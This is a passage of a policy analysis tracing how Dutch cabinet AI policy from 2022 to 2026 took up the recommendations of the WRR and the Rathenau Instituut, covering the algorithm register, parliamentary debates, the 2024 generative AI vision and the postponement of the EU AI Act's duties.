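In all three letters, the cabinet promised a compulsory algorithm register. Public bodies would keep their own registers, which had to include at least their high-risk algorithms, and a central website would combine the information. The provisional requirements covered an algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use was proportionate. Van Huffelen asked the organisations involved to publish the recently reviewed algorithms, as far as possible by the end of 2022.

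The three letters link the register to different sources. In no. 943 the cabinet presented it as in line with the WRR's recommendation on demystification. In no. 922 Van Huffelen connected it with the Rathenau Instituut's finding that a register can increase transparency. In no. 924 she wrote that the cabinet was carrying out the wish of the House.

The last explanation fits the dates best. The House adopted a motion for a register by Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks in January 2021, before either body had published its advice. A later motion by Laurens Dassen of Volt asked the government to make the register compulsory. Even the annex on Mission AI cites these two motions in its footnote on the legal obligation. The Rathenau Instituut had asked only for the register to be introduced faster, which implies that one was already planned.

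The WRR and the institute therefore supported a commitment that parliament had already demanded. Their influence would be easier to see in the details, but the cabinet did not adopt their most distinctive proposals, which were the WRR's conversation with the people affected and the institute's citizens' panels to help develop the information.

### The committee debate of 25 January 2023

Four members of the Digital Affairs committee discussed the response to the WRR with Adriaansens and Van Huffelen, and they judged it differently (*Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). All four mentioned ChatGPT, which had been released two months earlier.

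Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV was the harshest critic. She called the response one big evasive manoeuvre, window dressing and an insult to the WRR. She complained that six members of the government had taken nearly a year to produce a list of plans, partnerships and consultations without a timetable. When the chair pointed to the register and the new supervisor, she accepted them as the only real results.

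She was also suspicious of the money for digital skills. She first gave the amount as €200 million a year instead of €2 million, but her main objection was that the cabinet had put an AI label on a fund for people who cannot use a computer. Van Huffelen replied that demystification includes digital skills but requires much more, including explaining what AI is.

Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD agreed with the substance of the response, though she thought some steps might need to happen faster. She had planned to criticise the cabinet on AI diplomacy but changed her mind after hearing Adriaansens list the cabinet's international activities. She also believed the talks between senior officials already provided the coordination the WRR wanted.

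Van Weerdenburg and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, who chaired the meeting, read the answer on the coordination centre as a refusal. Adriaansens told them not to confuse the means with the end. She said the officials' committee, the Dutch AI Coalition of about 500 organisations and a new directorate at the data protection authority would provide coordination, and that an outside centre would shift responsibility away from the ministries. Van Weerdenburg objected that parliament could not see what happened in talks between officials. She requested another short debate so that she could put motions to the House.

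Adriaansens also said that AI policy had developed while the WRR was writing its report, and conceded that the cabinet might not have connected the two well enough. This helps to explain why so much of the annex describes existing work. She promised to use the WRR's recommendations in later progress reports.

Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks asked about the human rights tests, which she wanted to be compulsory, binding and transparent. She feared they would be only advisory, as the letters of 7 October allowed. Van Huffelen answered that they were compulsory and binding, and cited the articles of the draft AI Act that required developers of high-risk systems to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Act was still under negotiation, and its requirement for developers was different from an IAMA, which the public body using the algorithm carries out. Bouchallikh nevertheless took the answer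 as a commitment.

She also asked whether the data protection authority had enough money to supervise algorithms. Van Huffelen considered the budget sufficient for now and agreed to review it every year. She said it would rise to €3.6 million the next year, although her letter gave that amount for 2026.

The two ministries did not quite agree on national rules. In no. 924, which Van Huffelen had also sent on Adriaansens's behalf, the cabinet promised additional Dutch legislation if the European negotiations did not produce sufficient protection against discrimination. When Dekker-Abdulaziz asked about a member state that wanted to protect human rights better than others, Adriaansens warned that stricter national rules would harm the Dutch position in the long term. She preferred to persuade other countries within the EU.

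Nobody mentioned the Rathenau Instituut during the debate. The agenda contained only the response to Mission AI, even though the cabinet had offered the three letters as a set. Three weeks later the same committee discussed algorithms in central government. Bouchallikh credited the institute with the question of when government should use algorithms at all, and asked how the cabinet weighed the alternatives (*Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). The response to *Algoritmes afwegen* was not on that agenda either.

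### The reply to the Senate in February 2023

The Rathenau Instituut had meanwhile helped the Senate, the upper house of parliament, examine AI and automated decisions by government. It wrote two notes with options for a working group of the Senate's justice committee. On 16 February 2023 Van Huffelen responded in *Reflectie op Notities van de Eerste Kamer over artificiële intelligentie* (2023). She wrote that the options fitted the direction of cabinet policy well and that it was too early to tell whether any gaps remained.

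Her answer on human rights tests was more cautious than her January answer. She agreed that they should become compulsory, but until the AI Act was final she would encourage public bodies to carry them out. She did not know exactly how many did so. She was still considering whether to publish the full results or share them only with regulators.

The notes included the option of legal requirements for explainability, one of the points that no. 922 had left unanswered. Van Huffelen now replied more fully that, under existing administrative law, a public body must explain why the facts led to its decision and cannot simply refer to an algorithm. The cabinet was collecting information about current practice that might help it decide whether an additional duty to explain was necessary.

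She was less willing to prohibit AI from making certain decisions without human involvement. European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, and she wanted to keep the exceptions for large numbers of simple decisions, where a human check would add little and might cause delay.

She also declined a separate "data budget", which would give parliament an overview of all data flows within government, as a financial budget does for spending. The cabinet wanted such an overview too, but preferred to appoint a chief data officer at each ministry and improve the ministries' records of the data they hold and share.

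## From the 2024 vision on generative AI to current policy

On 22 March 2023, five weeks after her reply to the Senate, Van Huffelen promised the House a study of AI's impact on society. She made the promise to Danai van Weerdenburg, the PVV member who had dismissed the response to the WRR as window dressing. In April the House adopted a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz and Queeny Rajkowski calling for a comprehensive vision on new AI products. They mainly meant generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request.

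The Interior Ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut for the study because the institute was independent and knew both policy and digitalisation, according to an annex to the Dutch government's *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI* of 18 January 2024. The institute published the study, *Generative AI*, in December 2023. The government used it within weeks, far sooner than the cabinet had responded to *Mission AI*.

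### What the institute found in 2023

For the study, which the institute calls a "scan", the researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts and held a workshop with twelve officials, six of them from the ministry that had requested it. One of the experts was Haroon Sheikh of the WRR, the first-named author of the English *Mission AI*. The two bodies were therefore in direct contact this time, although the scan does not show which points came from him.

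ChatGPT was only a year old, so there was little evidence to draw on. Most of the articles the researchers found predicted what generative AI might do or discussed its ethics, and few measured what happened when people used it. The researchers also had no time for a full analysis of existing policy, so their policy options are areas to examine further.

Their account of the technology describes the systems of 2023. A language model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to predict the next word. Because this training is general, developers can adapt one model to many tasks, whereas earlier AI systems usually learned only one. The same method also produces false statements that sound confident. When Google introduced Bard in the Netherlands, the chatbot named Hugo de Jonge, a CDA minister, as the VVD's lead candidate in the coming election. The Rathenau Instituut concluded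 that the systems were not yet good enough for medical diagnosis or decisions on the battlefield. Models have since become far more capable, so that conclusion is out of date as a general guide. The institute's concerns about work, democracy and corporate power depend much less on how accurate the systems are.

The institute grouped the risks under safety, human-centredness and justice, and treated the pressure on democracy as common to all of them. It saw many of the risks as familiar problems that generative AI makes worse. For example, preventing discrimination in learning systems was already hard, and the researchers thought it could not be guaranteed with models trained on so much data. Disinformation became easier to produce, the environmental burden of computing grew, and large technology companies gained another source of power.

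The institute called other risks new, mainly meaning that Dutch policy had paid them little attention in the previous four years. Its examples were copyright, automation at work and the influence of technology companies on science. Many universities cannot afford to train a large model and have little access to the data behind the companies' models, so they cannot easily check the companies' claims. The WRR had already raised the effect on jobs in 2021. The institute was also concerned about human development. A student who always lets a chatbot write the first draft may never learn to write one, and someone used to an endlessly patient AI companion may find other people harder to deal with.

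### The institute's advice moves closer to the WRR's

The Rathenau Instituut gave the government five options:

1. Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market.
2. Make sure that legal frameworks are future-proof.
3. Invest in international AI policy, to influence how technology companies innovate.
4. Set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible generative AI.
5. Encourage public debate on whether generative AI is desirable.

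The first option depends mostly on the AI Act, on which European negotiators reached a political agreement in the same month. Under the Act, developers have to check high-risk systems before selling them, and supervisors can have a system withdrawn. The institute saw a basic difficulty in this approach, because product safety law works with things inspectors can measure, such as the radiation from a telephone. The Act adds human rights, and there is no agreed measure of when the risk of discrimination is low enough, or for whom. The institute suggested strengthening the Act with a permit system, or with a duty to consult the supervisor before introducing an application with a large impact.

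In May 2022, the institute had told parliament that gaps in the law become visible only in a concrete application. But in the scan it examined whether the rules in six areas of law, from data protection to competition, were still adequate for a whole class of technology. One suggestion was to give data about a person's mood, speech, face and body the extra protection that European law already gives to health data. This approach is much closer to the broad legislative agenda that the WRR wanted, though it doesn't include a plan for amending particular statutes.

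The institute also filled two gaps in its 2022 advice. It had previously made no recommendation on corporate power. Now it doubted whether competition law was enough, because the companies also influence education, healthcare and journalism. It proposed public funding for alternatives, with the particle physics laboratory CERN as a possible model. On international policy, it cited the WRR's recommendation of "AI diplomacy", the clearest case of one body taking up the other's advice.

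The last option included a mild appeal for restraint. The institute asked every organisation and user to consider under what conditions they wanted to use generative AI and whether they could do so responsibly. It reported that some researchers had called on people not to use the technology at all, and that UNESCO opposed its use in education for children under 13, but it did not join those calls. It had been firmer with implementing agencies in *Algoritmes afwegen*, telling them to keep open the option of not profiling.

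### How the government used the two bodies

The vision opens by calling AI a system technology and cites *Opgave ai* in a footnote. The covering letter, the Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2024), uses the same description but does not cite the WRR there. The ministries had evidently adopted the term as their own.

The vision otherwise contains few references to the WRR. The Dutch government cites *Opgave ai* once more, for the view that the Netherlands is one of a group of EU countries whose specialisms can make them relevant internationally. It also mentions the WRR's advice to involve civil society in monitoring AI's effects, but none of the six actions listed directly below mentions civil society organisations. The vision also refers to a different WRR report, on work.

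The vision cites the scan in thirteen footnotes. Several support a single fact or risk, such as the possibility of inferring someone's mood from a conversation with a chatbot. The government was not always careful with the scan's material. The scan estimates that a conversation of 20 to 50 answers uses 500 millilitres of cooling water, about a bottle. The vision gives the amount as 50 milligrams, but also compares it to a bottle.

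The government organised its chapter on opportunities around three of the four roles the institute had described for generative AI, and credited the source. These were a learning tool, a production tool and a problem solver. It left out the fourth role, an experience, such as a chatbot that acts as a friend. It did include intimate contact with chatbots among the risks, again citing the scan.

In October 2022 the cabinet relied on its earlier conclusion that the legal framework was largely fit for algorithms. In the 2024 vision the Dutch government accepted that existing policy might not cover some risks adequately, and noted that the institute had warned of this too. It also cited the scan when it wrote that government should keep checking whether supervisors have enough knowledge, staff and money.

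The government based the vision on four principles: generative AI should be safe, be just, serve human wellbeing and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. The first three closely resemble the institute's three groups of risks, but the government linked its principles to its own digital strategies and did not credit the scan for them. Prosperity is the main addition. The institute had discussed sustainability under justice, as a question of who bears the burdens, while the government paired it with economic growth.

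To carry out the principles, the government set out six lines of action: cooperation, monitoring, legislation, knowledge and skills, innovation, and supervision. The table compares these actions with the institute's options. The last column is an interpretation.

| Option in the scan | Main plans in the vision | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Take harmful applications off the market | Carry out the AI Act and appoint supervisors; argue internationally for audits of the most advanced models before release | Partial; no permit system |
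| Future-proof laws | Keep monitoring whether laws such as copyright and data protection are sufficient | Partial; no date for a review |
| International AI policy | Help negotiate a Council of Europe treaty; support UN guidelines and standards for military AI | Close |
| Agenda for responsible generative AI | Support the Dutch language model GPT-NL, a government team for testing AI, and pilots | Close, but partly existing policy |
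| Public debate | Extend existing dialogues; include sessions by the Rathenau Instituut | Close |

Government policy that closely matches the institute's advice did not always result from it. The government had promised GPT-NL €13.5 million in November 2023, a month before the scan came out, and the institute itself used the project as an example. On public debate, the institute had announced its own dialogue programme, and the government listed the sessions planned for 2024 among its new actions.

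Central government's rules on its own use of generative AI were stricter than the institute's appeal. Before each use, an organisation had to assess privacy risks and the algorithm's effects, for example with an IAMA, and ask its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. Staff could not use tools that lacked a government contract and might break the law, unless the supplier and the user could show that they complied. The government stressed that this was not a ban and that it wanted experiments. Still, a year earlier Van Huffelen had told the Senate that she would do no more than encourage human rights tests until the AI Act was final.

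A second annex, the Dutch government's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, counts the vision and the scan together as fulfilling the promise to Van Weerdenburg and as meeting four motions, at least in part. Laurens Dassen, for instance, had asked for an analysis of AI's effects at each ministry, including on jobs and policymaking, but the vision discusses these effects only in general.

### The advisory body and the WRR's coordination centre

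One of the four motions, again by Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, dates from October 2023. They asked the government to investigate whether an advisory body could help it with AI developments that could not wait for new regulation, and whether an existing body could do this. In January of that year, Rajkowski still believed that talks between senior officials provided the coordination the WRR wanted.

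The Dutch government replied that it was exploring an AI advisory council or "Rapid Response Team AI" at the highest level. Like the coordination centre that the WRR had proposed and the cabinet had turned down in 2022, this body would bring knowledge about AI to ministers quickly but not make policy itself. But the WRR's centre was also meant to link ministries, regulators and implementing agencies, under a committee of ministers that could act on its findings. The new plan gave nobody the job of coordinating a response to problems the advisory body raised. The government based the idea on the motion and did not connect it with the WRR's proposal.

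The government had earlier considered a team that could intervene as well as advise. The Rathenau Instituut had doubts about this and asked what intervention would mean and how the team would relate to supervisors and to democratic control of policy. The vision mentions only an advisory role. The institute's questions may have contributed to this change, but the government gave no reason for it.

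The government was also only exploring the advisory body, along with other actions that had no funding yet. The outcomes were to go to the next cabinet as well. In January 2024, the WRR's most concrete institutional proposal therefore still had no real substitute.

### The shared recommendations after 2024

Both bodies had supported the algorithm register, and in October 2022 the cabinet promised to make it compulsory. In September 2025, a letter to parliament still discussed whether to do so. The delay affects both sets of advice, because neither body's ideas for informing the public work for systems that agencies leave out of the register. When registration is voluntary, agencies have the least reason to publish the systems they have doubts about.

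The government still cited *Algoritmes afwegen* on transparency in a July 2025 letter, more than three years after the institute published it.

The Dutch government reported in the vision that it had asked the Social and Economic Council (SER), an advisory body of employers, unions and independent experts, to study how AI affects productivity and the quantity and quality of work. The SER's advice on AI and work also used the WRR's term "system technology". This is evidence that the WRR's description of AI had caught on, but a body can use the term without adopting any of the WRR's eleven recommendations.

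The largest change for the WRR's recommendations came from the EU. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

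The postponement matters because the cabinet had answered several recommendations by pointing to the Act:

- **Training and certification.** The Act's requirement that competent, trained people oversee high-risk systems now takes effect six years after Mission AI at the earliest.
- **Feedback to developers.** The Act's rules for the exchange of information between developers and users are also among the postponed duties.
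- **Human rights tests.** These were not a WRR recommendation, but Van Huffelen had linked them to the Act when she answered Bouchallikh and the Senate. The Act's own assessment of effects on fundamental rights has moved to the later timetable too.

A benefits agency that introduced a new scoring system in early 2027 would still have to obey privacy and equal treatment law, but the Act would not yet require it to put trained people in charge of oversight. The government's voluntary courses and other interim measures now have to last longer than the cabinet expected.

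The delay does not affect everything the cabinet had left to Europe. To address the power of large companies, the cabinet relied mainly on the Digital Markets Act, a separate law, and in the vision it said it would press for that law to cover AI applications. The delay also does not prevent national action. In January 2024, well before the European duties were due to apply, the government's rules for generative AI in its own offices required an assessment before use. The government could set similar conditions for training or feedback in the public sector, which is roughly what the WRR had recommended.
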